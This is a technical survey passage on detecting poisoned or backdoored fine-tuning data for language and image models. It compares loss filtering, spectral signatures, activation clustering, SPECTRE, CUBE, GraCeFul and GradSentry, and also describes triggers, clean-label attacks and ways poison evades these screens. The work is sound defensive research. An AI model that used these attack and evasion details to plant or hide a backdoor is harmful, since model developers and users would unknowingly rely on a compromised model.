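| Harmless requests on sensitive topics | Self-harm prevention or overdose harm reduction | Direct refusal | 92.4 and 34.8 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

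At a false-positive rate of up to 5%, flagging high perplexity caught 2.8% of the poisoned multiple-choice questions and none of the other poison. Reversing the loss ranking gives AUROCs of 0.971, 1.000 and 1.000, because reversal turns an AUROC of x into 1 − x. The paper acknowledges that filtering in the opposite direction may help. It doesn't explain why the reversed ranking works better, but the way the team built the data suggests several reasons.

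The poisoned responses are very uniform. A model that has learned to label text about AI as negative can predict every poisoned label with confidence, whereas for an ordinary tweet it has to determine which of three labels fits. Direct refusals also resemble one another much more than full, helpful answers do.

Timing probably matters as well. Wan and colleagues' attack succeeded only 21.4% of the time after two epochs and needed ten to reach 92.8%, so they measured the loss before the model had properly learned the backdoor. The 2026 models were trained for two epochs in total, and by the end they showed the backdoor behaviour in 92% to 100% of tests with this kind of data. The 2026 datasets for the first two tasks also contained 1,000 poisoned examples each, ten times as many as Wan and colleagues used. If this explanation is right, the loss on poisoned examples starts high, falls through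 the range of the clean ones and ends up below it. Wan and colleagues' six-epoch result, which was close to random, would fit the middle of that decline.

The low perplexity of the poisoned prompts may reflect who wrote them more than the poisoning itself. The clean tweets came from real users, while the team generated the texts about AI, and GPT-2 gives higher perplexity to slang and broken sentences than to tidy prose. On the multiple-choice task, where the poisoned questions differed from the clean ones only in how the option letters looked, the perplexities were close. If a contractor wrote poisoned examples in the same way as the rest of the delivery, perplexity would not separate them from the clean ones.

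Since the screener can't know whether poisoned examples will score high or low, it seems natural to flag both ends of the ranking. As an idealised case, suppose the clean scores follow a bell curve and the poisoned scores have the same spread but lie two standard deviations higher. Flagging only high scores, with a false-positive rate of 5%, gives a recall of 64%. Splitting the 5% between the two ends lowers recall to 52%. If the poisoned scores instead lie two standard deviations lower, flagging high scores catches practically none of them, while flagging both ends still catches 52%. Keeping recall at 64% in either case would double the false positives, from about 5,000 to about 10,000 in a delivery of 100,000.

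That seems an acceptable tradeoff for a buyer who doesn't know what the poison looks like. In practice, though, many clean examples will also rank low, because short factual answers, yes-or-no labels, boilerplate and legitimate refusals all have a low loss. The clean task examples in the refusal experiment had helpful answers, so low loss singled out the poisoned refusals far better than it would in a delivery with many legitimate ones. Comparing each example only with others of the same task, length and response type should reduce this problem, but it leaves fewer examples in each group.

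Flagging the examples with the highest and lowest losses also misses poison with middling loss. High-loss filtering did no better than chance on the backdoor in *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, and removing the low-loss half instead would have done about as badly. There is no obvious reason for a covertly biased answer such as "A software intermediary" to have an extreme loss either.

### General-purpose anomaly detectors

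Other detectors learn what normal text in a collection looks like and score each item by how far it departs from that. In September 2026, *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* tested three of them on 5,040 clean mathematics examples and 100 poisoned ones. CVDD learns a set of vectors that describe normal text, DATE trains a model on artificial prediction tasks, and SIK converts text embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) into sparse features. Each poisoned record paired a request for a question on a given topic with a mathematics problem as the response. These records were meant to make the finished model reveal questions that other people had contributed.

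Each detector scored the prompts alone, the responses alone and the two together, and flagged the most unusual 2%. This cutoff matched the true poison rate, which a buyer wouldn't know. Five of the nine combinations of detector and text found no poison. The best, CVDD on responses, appears to have caught 38 poisoned responses among its 103 flags. A language model that judged the quality of each record caught 4% of the poison.

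These detectors look for text that differs from the rest, and a well-formed mathematics problem doesn't stand out in a mathematics dataset. But the team also removed duplicates before running the detectors, which probably hid the clearest clue, the repetition of the poisoned prompts. The attack used five topics with 20 examples each and a fixed wording for the request, so only five distinct poisoned prompts seem to have remained. If so, DATE's 40% recall on prompts means it found two of the five, among about 100 flags.

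In the original data, each of those five prompts would have appeared 20 times, so counting repeated prompts would probably have ranked them at or near the top. The attack also placed each problem in the data twice, as the response in a poisoned record and as the prompt in an ordinary one, so searching for responses that also occur as prompts should have exposed nearly all the poison. The paper reports neither check. A poisoner who expected these checks could vary the wording of the requests and paraphrase the problems, and the screener would then have to look for similar meanings instead of matching text.

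## Spectral signatures and activation clustering on labelled data

A poisoned example can have ordinary wording and an ordinary loss. But a model that has learned the backdoor must respond to the trigger, and that response may show in its representations, the vectors of internal activations it produces for each example. These vectors are often thousands of numbers long. Spectral signatures and activation clustering, two screens designed for classifiers in 2018, search these vectors for signs of poisoning, one label at a time.

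### Spectral signatures

Suppose an attacker adds a brown pixel to photographs of cars and labels them "cat". Everything else in the picture points to "car", so the pixel is the only clue that predicts the label, and training strengthens the model's response to it. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, reasoned that the poisoned cars should then lie off to one side of the real cats. Their procedure has seven steps:

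1. Train a model on the delivered data.
2. Take all examples with one label and record a representation of each from one of the model's later layers.
3. Subtract the group's average representation from each of them.
4. Find the top singular vector v, the direction in which the group varies most.
5. Score each example by its squared projection onto that direction, τᵢ = ((rᵢ − r̄) · v)², where rᵢ is its representation and r̄ is the average.
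6. Remove the examples with the highest scores. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of poisoned examples that the group is thought to contain.
7. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch on what is left.

Step 6 depends on a guess about how many examples are poisoned in each label, and it removes examples from every label based on that guess. With ten labels and an allowance of 250 poisoned examples in each, the screen removes 3,750 examples. If the attacker targeted only one label, precision is below 7% even when the screen catches every poisoned example.

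Tran and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images for each of ten labels. They marked images from one class with a single pixel, an X or an L, then added them to another class as 5% (250 images) or 10% (500 images) of that class. Their main results cover eight attacks at each rate. With 500 poisoned images, the model gave the attacker's label to between 90% and 99.9% of marked test images, and one round of removal left at most seven poisoned images in the data. With 250, at most 24 remained in seven of the attacks and 57 in the eighth, where the backdoor had worked only 74% of the time. After retraining, the models misclassified marked images about as often as models trained without poisoned images.

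The method also worked on a more varied class. With cats and dogs merged into "pets" and marked cars added, it removed every poisoned car in all eight runs. It didn't work on raw pixels, because the natural variation between photographs hid the mark.

### How far away the poison has to be

Tran and colleagues give a condition under which the method is guaranteed to work. Let Δ be the difference between the average clean and the average poisoned representation in a label group, ε the group's poison rate, and σ² an upper limit on the variance of either kind in any direction. The condition is

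‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε

If the condition holds, some threshold on the projection separates clean from poisoned examples, with less than a fraction ε of the clean ones beyond it and less than a fraction ε of the poisoned ones inside it. At a 5% poison rate, with ε = 0.05, recall is above 95% and the false-positive rate is below 5%, but precision could be only about 50%.

The constant 6 deserves a check, because the published proof contains a slip. The proof starts from the covariance of the mixed group,

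Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_clean + εΣ_poison + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ

The last term is the poison's contribution, and it pulls the top direction v towards Δ. How far it pulls follows from the formula:

(v · Δ)² ≥ ‖Δ‖² − σ²/(ε(1 − ε))

When ‖Δ‖² is 6σ²/ε and ε is below one half, the right-hand side is at least 4σ²/ε. The paper gives a bound of 2σ²/ε, which is true but too weak for the next step, which requires 4σ²/ε. The constant 6 is large enough up to this point, but the next step also omits a factor of 1 − 2ε. With that factor restored, 6 is large enough for poison rates up to about 5%, and at 10% the same argument requires about 7.4. Tran and colleagues say they did not try to optimise the constants, and their finite-sample version uses 10.

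For a buyer, the poison rate ε matters more than the constant, because the distance needed for the guarantee grows in proportion to 1/√ε, from about 11σ at 5% to 24σ at 1% and 49σ at 0.25%.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. For example, suppose the clean examples of one label have variance 1 in one direction and variance 4 in a perpendicular direction. The poisoned examples have the same spread but are shifted by 10 along the first direction. This shift adds ε(1 − ε) × 10² to the variance along the first direction.

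At a 5% poison rate, the poison adds 4.75 to the variance along the first direction, for a total of 5.75. That exceeds 4, so the first direction becomes the top one. The poisoned examples lie about 9.5 from the group's average along it and score around 90, while clean ones rarely score above 12. The screen works well here, even though the condition requires a distance of 22.

At a poison rate of 0.2%, the shift adds only 0.2 to the variance along the first direction, bringing it to 1.2. The variance along the second is still 4, so the screen scores every example along the second direction, where poisoned and clean examples look alike. It misses the poisoned examples even though they are still ten standard deviations from the clean average along the first direction. The first direction has the larger variance only when the poison rate is above about 3.1%.

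These are rates within a label group, which is why labels help so much. In the earlier example, the 250 poisoned records are 0.25% of the delivery, but they would be 5% of a group of 5,000 that contained them all. With most instruction data, the screener has to define the groups, and loses this advantage if the poisoned records end up scattered across them.

### Activation clustering

In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018), the starting point is that a poisoned example and a clean one can get the same label for different reasons. The model calls one sign a speed limit because of the number on it and another because it recognises a stop sign with a sticky note. The method looks for two populations in each label group:

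1. Train a model on the delivered data and record the activations of its last hidden layer for every example.
2. Group the activations by label.
3. Reduce each group to about ten dimensions with independent component analysis, which finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.
4. Split each group in two with k-means. This algorithm assigns every example to the nearer of two centres, moves each centre to the average of its examples and repeats until nothing changes.
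5. Decide whether one of the two clusters is poison.

The last step is the hardest because k-means returns two clusters whether or not there is any poison. Chen and colleagues tried three ways to judge whether a cluster is poisoned. The one that needs the least computation uses cluster size. If the screener believes at most 15% of a label's examples could be poisoned, a cluster below that share is suspect.

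Another is the silhouette score, which measures how well two clusters fit the data. An example's score is (b − a)/max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other members of its own cluster and b is its average distance to the members of the other cluster. A high average score across the group suggests that it contains two distinct populations.

In the third, exclusionary reclassification, the screener trains a new model without the suspect cluster and uses it to classify the cluster's members. The new model should give most clean examples their delivered label and most poisoned ones the label of the class they came from. The screener divides the number of examples given their delivered label by the number given the most common other label, and treats a ratio below 1 as a sign of poison.

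On handwritten digits with 10% of each class poisoned, the clusters matched the division between poisoned and clean images with 99.97% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels instead gave 58.6%. On traffic signs, where stop signs with a sticky note carried the label "speed limit", accuracy was 100% with 15% or 33% of the class poisoned. (At 10% or less, the team couldn't get the backdoor to work in the first place.)

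Chen and colleagues also tested the method on text. They took positive film reviews from Rotten Tomatoes, added the signature "-travelerthehorse" at the end, labelled them as negative and mixed them into the training data of a sentiment classifier, so that about a tenth of the negative class was poisoned. The method again separated all the poisoned reviews from the clean ones, with 4,798 reviews in one cluster and 479 in the other. When the team extracted the main topics of each cluster, those of the smaller one included the signature along with "good" and "fun", which are unexpected in negative reviews.

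This early result on language is encouraging but easy to overrate, because the attack had two weaknesses. Its signature was an invented word that appears in no unpoisoned review, so the word counts described earlier would have ranked it first without any training. The poisoned reviews were also plainly mislabelled. A backdoor tied to an ordinary name, with responses that look correct, has neither weakness.

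Of the three ways of judging clusters, reclassification worked much better than silhouette scores. Silhouette scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.33 for poisoned groups and from 0.07 to 0.11 for clean ones, so the ranges overlapped, and one group of traffic signs scored 0.09 both with and without poison. The reclassification ratio was at most 0.13 for poisoned clusters and at least 3.5 for clean ones. However, reclassification requires a new training run for each suspect cluster, and it works only if the poisoned examples are mislabelled. A clean-label example belongs to its labelled class, so a model trained without it would probably predict the delivered label, and the example would pass as clean.

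Most clean groups split roughly in half, but two split 70 to 30. A buyer who considers a poison rate of 30% possible can't rule out poison in those two groups by cluster size, and a buyer who sets the limit at 5% would wrongly flag any honest subgroup that small. Chen and colleagues tested the effect of honest subgroups by merging the digits 7, 8 and 9 into one class, and the method still found the poison. They suspect it worked because the model didn't have to distinguish a 7 from an 8 when both had the same label. A language model does have to treat a recipe differently from a legal question, so honest subgroups in its data could separate as sharply as poison.

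### What SPECTRE adds

In the worked example, the spectral method failed at 0.2% because clean data varied more in another direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, found that this is common in real image data. Their remedy is to estimate how the clean examples vary, then rescale the data so that clean variance is 1 in every direction, a step called whitening. In the example, variance in the second direction shrinks from 4 to 1 while variance in the first stays at 1.2, so the poison's direction now has the largest variance.

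The screener doesn't know which examples are clean. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the whole group, poison included, gives every direction variance 1, and the signal disappears. SPECTRE therefore uses a robust estimator, which is designed to recover the mean and covariance of the majority even when a small share of the data is corrupt. Such estimators need many examples relative to the number of dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images per label, but the representations have 4,096 dimensions, so SPECTRE first projects the data onto a much smaller number of directions, which it chooses automatically.

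It then scores each whitened representation hᵢ with

τᵢ = hᵢᵀQhᵢ / Tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(S − I)/(‖S‖ − 1))

Here S is the covariance of all the whitened data, ‖S‖ is its largest eigenvalue and I is the identity matrix. With α = 0, the score is proportional to the squared length of hᵢ, so all directions count equally. With a very large α, only the top direction counts. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4 as a compromise, because poison sometimes stands out in one direction and sometimes a little in several. In one test with 250 poisoned images, α = 0 left 69 of them in the data, using only the top direction left 97, and α = 4 left 30.

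The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 before screening and after applying each screen and retraining. In the "three pixels" attacks, each poisoned image contained one of three trigger pixels, which spread the poison over several directions.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No screen | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 94% | 0% | 82% | 0% |
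| One pixel | 250 | 89% | 88% | 90% | 0% |
| One pixel | 125 | 63% | 83% | 84% | 0% |
| Three pixels | 500 | 99% | 97% | 96% | 0% |
| Three pixels | 125 | 62% | 35% | 55% | 0% |

In the third row, the spectral screen removed clean images and left the poison, so the poison's share of the class rose. In the second row, the original method also did worse than in Tran and colleagues' own tests, where it removed most of the poison at the same count. The different mark and pair of classes may have been enough to change the outcome.

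Much of SPECTRE's advantage comes from its robust covariance estimate. In a test with 125 images poisoned with a one-pixel trigger, it caught none without whitening, 51 when whitening with the ordinary covariance, and 124 with the robust estimate. It also found every poisoned image in nine clean-label tests, including some with only 62 poisoned images in a class of about 5,000. In one of those, the spectral screen found none and clustering found five.

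SPECTRE was given the poison rate, which a buyer does not know, and uses it both in the robust estimate and to decide how many examples to remove. The theory behind the estimator assumes that clean data follow a bell curve in every direction, but real representations do so only roughly. *Towards a Defense against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning* later offered what it calls the first theoretical justification for SPECTRE, in a simplified setting.

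### Poison that lies close to clean data

All of these methods assume latent separability, which means that a trained model's internal representations of poisoned examples differ from those of clean examples with the same label. Attackers can try to reduce this difference.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, built poisoned images with correct labels and no visible trigger. The images look like the target class to a person, but their representations resemble those of images from another class with the trigger added. The team mixed 100 of them with 800 clean images and ran the spectral screen, which flagged 135 of the 900. Although the team had specified which class to examine, the screen found none of the poisoned images in eight of ten class pairs, and found 55 and 8 in the other two.

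Flagging 135 images at random would have caught about 15 poisoned ones in each pair, so chance can't explain finding none in any of the eight. The poisoned images must have scored lower than most clean ones, perhaps because they were near the middle of the group along its top direction. The loss ranking described earlier also put poisoned examples at the opposite end from the one expected.

Saha and colleagues' set-up put the screen at a disadvantage in one respect. They trained only the last layer of the network, so the representations came from a model that had not been trained on the poison. Training therefore could not amplify the trigger in those representations, as Tran and colleagues argued it does.

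In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) challenged the assumption that poisoned and clean examples separate in a model's latent space. They trained the whole network on CIFAR-10 with 150 poisoned images and compared six existing attacks with two of their own, one that blends a faint picture into the image and one that adds small patches. In both new attacks, some images with a trigger keep their correct labels, so the model cannot rely on the trigger alone and has to combine it with the rest of the image. This leaves the poisoned images closer to the clean ones in that space. The table gives the share of poison that each screen removed, and includes SCAn, another method that relies on separation.

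| Screen | Six existing attacks | New attack, blended picture | New attack, patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13% | 10% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% |
| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 7% | 0% |

SPECTRE did very well against the existing attacks, with a false-positive rate of 0.2%, but failed almost completely against the new ones. The new attacks still succeeded 69% and 95% of the time after SPECTRE filtered the data and the model was retrained. Activation clustering had trouble even with the older attacks and caught more than a third of the poison in only one of the six. The spectral screen discarded 15% of the images in data with no poison.

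The screens began to detect the new attacks again when Qi and colleagues raised the number of poisoned images to 1,000. SPECTRE removed 67% of the poisoned images when they left out the correctly labelled trigger images. Someone who already knew which images were poisoned could also still find some difference between them and the clean ones, so a better method might find it too.

An attacker who uses a natural-language trigger may get part of this protection without extra work. An ordinary delivery will contain many records in which users called Michael asked normal questions and received normal answers. Like the correctly labelled trigger images, these records teach the model that the name alone doesn't determine the response. They could also weaken the backdoor, as those images did in the experiments, where the blended-picture attack succeeded less often.

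### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that the difficulty of detecting poisoned examples extends beyond a few clever attacks, because a trigger is just another feature of the data and nothing in the data marks it as malicious.

One experiment added computer-generated hats to pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large photograph collection, without changing the labels. A model trained on the result was more likely to predict "cat" when someone added a hat to another picture. The altered training images were all correctly labelled, and an honest photographer could have supplied them, so it is unclear whether a screen should flag them.

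An attacker may not have to touch the data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can push models trained on the ordinary ImageNet data towards the label "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers have a similar effect for "deer" on CIFAR-10. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 normally trained models downloaded from the internet and found 315 such natural backdoors. In one model for film reviews, adding the word "tomatoes" flipped the classification of 90% of test reviews.

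Two deliveries could contain identical files, one from an honest vendor who happened to photograph cats in hats and the other from an attacker who wanted hats to trigger the label "cat". Any procedure that uses only the files must flag the same examples in both, so it is wrong about one of them unless the screener assumes something about what clean data or attacks look like. Khaddaj and colleagues support this argument with examples rather than a formal proof, but this version of it seems hard to refute.

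They then go through the assumptions behind existing defences. Separability fails against attacks like those of Qi and colleagues. Some methods assume that the trigger is small, but it can be as large as a hat. Others assume that poisoned examples don't help the model on clean data, though a well-made clean-label example can. Still others assume that every feature a model needs appears in more examples than an attacker could poison, but real datasets contain many useful features that are rare.

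Their own proposal is to assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They define g(k) as the model's average performance on examples with a given feature when exactly k training examples have it, and the feature's strength as

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A working backdoor must have high strength at some number of poisoned examples, because performance on trigger inputs goes from poor to good as those examples are added. If another feature is stronger, it would make a better backdoor than the attacker's, so the screener would want to know about it anyway.

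To estimate strength, the team trained 100,000 small models per attack, each on a random part of CIFAR-10. They then removed the 10% of images most associated with the strongest feature (20% in one case) and retrained. In all eight attacks, the new model's accuracy on images with the trigger came within one percentage point of its accuracy on clean images. Training 100,000 language models to check a delivery is impractical, but there are approximations of this kind of calculation that need less compute.

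The older screens did poorly in the same experiments. In one attack with wrong labels on 1.5% of the data, accuracy on trigger images was 20% with no defence, 20% after activation clustering, 20% after SPECTRE and 31% after spectral signatures. Across the six attacks with SPECTRE results, SPECTRE raised that accuracy by at most nine points. This contradicts both Hayase and colleagues' tests and the results on existing attacks in Qi and colleagues' table, even though Khaddaj and colleagues used SPECTRE's published code. Khaddaj and colleagues don't explain the difference. It is unlikely that there was too little poison to detect, since 1.5% of CIFAR-10 is 750 images. The network and the triggers were different, and SPECTRE may depend on such details more than its original tests suggested. Buyers should check that SPECTRE catches poison seeded in their own data before relying on it.

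The strongest-feature assumption can also fail. One attack poisoned 5% of the data, but half of that was enough to implant the backdoor fully. Because more poison made no difference, the backdoor's measured strength was close to zero, and the method barely separated poisoned images from clean ones. Training each model on 30% of the data instead of 50% fixed this, but the team could see the failure because it knew which images were poisoned.

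A clean dataset also has a strongest feature, and the method would remove the examples that share it. In instruction data, these might be examples the developer paid for, such as refusals of dangerous requests. Someone still has to read the flagged examples, work out what they have in common and decide whether the model should learn it.

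## Representation and gradient screens on language-model data

To use spectral signatures or activation clustering on data without labels, the screener has to choose which examples to compare. They also have to choose the model, layer and tokens to take representations from, and whether to train the model on the delivered data first. Each choice can hide a cluster of poisoned examples or make clean examples look like one.

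### Which examples to compare

Suppose a delivery of 100,000 records contains 250 poisoned ones, in which a user called Michael gets a refusal. If the screener groups records by type of response and 5,000 of them are refusals, the poisoned records make up 5% of that group. Grouping by topic would work much worse, because with 50 equal-sized topics and Michael's questions spread evenly among them, each group of 2,000 would contain five poisoned records, or 0.25%. If the trigger were a topic instead, such as disputes with landlords, grouping by topic would work better, because all 250 poisoned records would fall into one group and make up 12.5% of it.

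A group can also contain too little clean data. In Sun and colleagues' benchmark, the ten poisoned poems were the only poems of their kind, so grouping by task would put them in a group with no clean examples. The spectral method subtracts the group's average from every example, which in this case removes what the poisoned poems have in common. Very broad groups cause the opposite problem. If recipes and legal questions share a group, the clearest split is between those two kinds, and the rarer kind will look like poison.

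Since the screener doesn't know the trigger, trying several groupings makes sense, but the false alarms add up. Five groupings that each independently flag 5% of the clean data will together flag about 23% of it.

### Which representations to use

Most current language models produce a vector for every token at every layer, and each vector depends only on the text up to that token. The vector at the last token of the prompt can therefore reflect a trigger in the prompt but not the response. The vector at the end of the response can reflect both, but the final token is often a full stop, and its vector may mostly encode that the text is ending. Averaging over all tokens avoids relying on one position but weakens local signals. If poisoning changes the vectors of 10 tokens out of 200, the average moves only a twentieth as far as those ten do.

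Early layers mostly represent the wording of the text, while late layers mostly represent what the model will write next, so a backdoor should be more visible in the late layers.

Before trial training, a question about birds from Michael has almost the same representation as one from Anna. A model that has learned the backdoor treats the two differently, which can separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. But a trial run helps only if the backdoor forms, and in Clarke and colleagues' experiments it sometimes didn't when the team trained on the poisoned batch alone. Training can also create misleading clusters, such as one around a harmless phrase that only one of the vendor's annotators uses.

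### Results on code models

Researchers have tested activation clustering and spectral signatures on programming tasks, where the model produces text or code instead of a class label. An early test of activation clustering, in *You Autocomplete Me* (2020), assumed the defender had files from the attacker's poisoning set, which no buyer has. Later studies often use code summarisation, in which a model describes what a function does. On that task, *Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Code Models* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that spectral signatures caught about 95% of poisoned examples with a fixed trigger but only 1.42% when the trigger varied with the input. Activation clustering worked badly for every trigger they tried.

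Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, tested whether better settings would improve detection. They varied k, the number of directions used to score examples, from 1 to 50; the share of data removed (10% or 15%); and the model that supplied the representations (CodeBERT or CodeT5, two small code models). They tested all 28 combinations against three kinds of trigger at three poison rates. The table gives the attack success rate after filtering and retraining, with the settings from earlier studies (including k = 10) and with the best of the 28.

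| Trigger | Poison rate | Usual settings | Best settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed code | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed code | 5% | 98% | 28% |
| Fixed code | 10% | 100% | 42% |
| Randomly varied code | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Randomly varied code | 5% | 100% | 4% |
| Randomly varied code | 10% | 100% | 99% |
| Adapted to each input | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each input | 5% | 0% | 0% |
| Adapted to each input | 10% | 39% | 14% |

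According to Le and colleagues, the usual settings are suboptimal in six of the nine cases, and the best ones lower the attack success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points. Their figures show a lower success rate in only five cases, which would make the average 50 points. A buyer couldn't choose settings this way, because they picked the best one for each attack by measuring how often a known backdoor still worked.

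The more useful finding is that the filters worked better with a larger k when poison was rare. At a poison rate of 1%, the backdoor succeeded 10.8% of the time on average when k was 10 or more, and 97.8% when k was 3 or less. A larger k covers more directions, so this fits the earlier example in which rare poison lay along a direction other than the most variable one. At poison rates of 5% and 10%, the differences between high and low k are well within the margin of error. The filters always removed at least 10% of the data, so at a 1% poison rate at least 90% of the removed examples were clean.

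The team repeated the 1% test on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B. Raising k from 10 to 50 halved the success rate for two triggers, from 100% to 50% and from 25% to 12.5%. The fixed trigger stayed at 100%. These round percentages suggest the test had very few cases.

Across all their settings, recall turned out to be a weak guide to whether the backdoor survived, with a rank correlation of 0.31. The share of clean examples in the remaining data did better, at 0.76. The reason is probably that the same recall leaves different amounts of poison at different poison rates:

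share of poison left = poison rate × (1 − recall) / (1 − share removed)

If a screen removes 10% of the data and catches 90% of the poisoned examples, about 0.1% of the remaining data is poisoned when the original poison rate was 1%, and about 1.1% when it was 10%. A developer can calculate this remaining rate only when it knows which examples are poisoned, as in a copy of the dataset to which it has deliberately added poison.

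Le and colleagues gave every poisoned function the same summary. Improta (2025), in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, tested poison with more varied responses. Each poisoned record kept its plain-English request but replaced the secure code with insecure code that did the same job. The poison used no trigger, and the insecure code looked plausible. The training sets had about 1,200 examples, 5% to 20% poisoned.

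The results are given as F1 scores, 2PR/(P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. The best F1 was 0.34 for spectral signatures and 0.40 for activation clustering. Both scores came at a poison rate of 20%, where flagging every example would give 0.33. On clean data, activation clustering with one of the models flagged between 1% and 61% of the examples, depending on the clustering algorithm.

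The poor spectral result may be due more to the source of the representations than to the method. The models in this study have an encoder, which processes the request, and a separate decoder, which writes the code. The spectral screen used only the encoder's output, and the requests looked the same whether the code was secure or not. The models also may not have learned the poison at all, since Improta didn't measure how often they wrote insecure code after training.

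Semgrep, a program that searches code for known security flaws, did better than either representation method. At a 5% poison rate, it found 35 of the 60 poisoned examples, with 80 false alarms. It could do this because someone had already written rules for this kind of harm. Such rules are much harder to write for a subtle bias in ordinary prose.

### CUBE

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (2022) introduced CUBE, a clustering method for text. The screener trains a model briefly on the delivery, records each example's last hidden state and compresses these vectors to a few dimensions. The HDBSCAN algorithm then looks for dense regions. Unlike k-means with k = 2, it doesn't force the data into exactly two clusters.

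CUBE catches poisoned examples but also discards many clean ones. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested it with Llama-2-7B on four question-answering datasets, each 10% poisoned. Recall was 100% throughout and F1 ranged from 25% to 70%, which together imply that only 14% to 54% of the flagged examples were poisoned. On one of the datasets, WebQA, the loss of clean examples lowered the model's accuracy by eight or nine percentage points.

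In a plot of CUBE's representations for one dataset, clean examples formed separate clusters, as the poisoned ones did. Zhao and colleagues later ran CUBE on the same four datasets without any poison, and it discarded between 9% and 43% of the examples.

### GraCeFul: clustering gradients

Wu and colleagues proposed a method of their own, GraCeFul, which clusters gradients instead of representations. Like GradSentry, it needs no example of the bad behaviour to compare gradients with. Both screens use the gradient of the model's output layer, a matrix that converts the model's final vectors into a score for every token in its vocabulary. In Llama-2-7B, this matrix has 32,000 rows, one per token, and 4,096 columns. The gradient for one example is

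G = Σ (pₜ − eₜ)hₜᵀ

The sum runs over the tokens the model is trained to produce, normally those of the response. For each position t, pₜ contains the model's probabilities for every possible token, eₜ has a 1 for the actual token and 0 elsewhere, and hₜ is the model's final vector at that position. Tokens the model already predicts confidently add almost nothing to the sum.

GraCeFul then works as follows:

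1. Calculate G for each example separately, without any trial training.
2. Apply a two-dimensional discrete cosine transform. This operation, also used in JPEG compression, rewrites the matrix as a sum of slow and fast waves.
3. Keep the slowest eighth of the waves in each dimension. This leaves 1/64 of the numbers, or about two million per example.
4. Reduce these to 32 numbers with principal component analysis, which keeps the directions of greatest variation.
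5. Split the examples into two clusters by hierarchical clustering, with cosine similarity as the measure of closeness.
6. Discard the smaller cluster.

The cosine transform comes from earlier work suggesting that models learn a backdoor faster than a normal task at low frequencies. The order of tokens in a vocabulary is largely arbitrary, so a low-frequency pattern across it is hard to interpret, and the transform may work mainly as compression.

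Wu and colleagues tested GraCeFul with three kinds of inserted words or sentences as triggers, again at a 10% poison rate. On three of the four datasets, recall was at least 98.4% and F1 at least 99.2%. On WebQA, it missed about 40 of 340 poisoned examples, but the measured attack success rate after retraining was still 0% in all 12 tests. The team counted only exact matches with the expected response, which they call a lower bound, so the tests could have missed a partly learned backdoor.

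Filtering with gradients from the last attention layer worked about as well as filtering with gradients from the output layer. But when the filter used gradients from the first attention layer, the backdoors still succeeded 60% to 99% of the time.

Because GraCeFul always makes two clusters and discards one, it removes data even from a clean delivery. In Zhao and colleagues' tests without poison, it discarded 4%, 8% and 22% of three datasets and 48% of WebQA. Scale is also a problem because storing two million numbers for each of 100,000 examples takes about 800 gigabytes at four bytes per number, even before clustering.

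### GradSentry: scoring each gradient separately

GradSentry scores each example using only its own gradient. Zhao and colleagues reason that a clean example mostly reinforces directions the model already uses. They expect a poisoned example's gradient to spread over more directions, because the example has to both preserve normal behaviour and teach the backdoor.

The method keeps the first eighth of the rows and columns of G and calculates the 16 largest singular values, σ₁ to σ₁₆. These measure the gradient's strength along 16 perpendicular directions. It converts them to shares and takes their entropy, divided by the highest possible value:

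pⱼ = σⱼ / (σ₁ + … + σ₁₆)

H̄ = −(Σ pⱼ log pⱼ) / log 16

(To avoid taking the logarithm of zero, it replaces any σⱼ below 10⁻¹² with that value.)

H̄ is 0 if the whole gradient lies in one direction and 1 if it is spread equally across all 16. It is about 0.50 if each singular value is half the one before, and about 0.79 if each is three-quarters of the one before.

GradSentry sets its threshold using a histogram of all the scores, smoothed with a Gaussian curve whose width is 1.06 × (standard deviation) × N^(−1/5) for N examples. It places the threshold at the lowest point between the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1, and treats every example above it as poisoned. If there aren't two clear peaks, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

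This rule works well for a dataset with 10% poison. At 0.25%, the upper peak would be tiny, and a few unusual clean examples could form a similar one. The fixed value of 0.7 isn't a safe substitute either. In tests with full fine-tuning, the best threshold was between 0.81 and 0.82 for WebQA and around 0.75 for the other three datasets.

In May 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported tests on Llama-2-7B with the four datasets Wu and colleagues had used. The triggers were rare tokens, a fixed sentence, words placed in several parts of the prompt, and a Biblical writing style. At the default poison rate of 10%, recall was 100% in all 16 combinations of dataset and trigger, and the attack success rate after filtering was 0%. Recall stayed at 100% at a poison rate of 1%.

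F1 was above 97% on three datasets but only 70% to 73% on WebQA, which implies many false alarms. For the rare-token trigger on WebQA, F1 was 71.5%, so precision was

0.715 / (2 − 0.715) = 0.556

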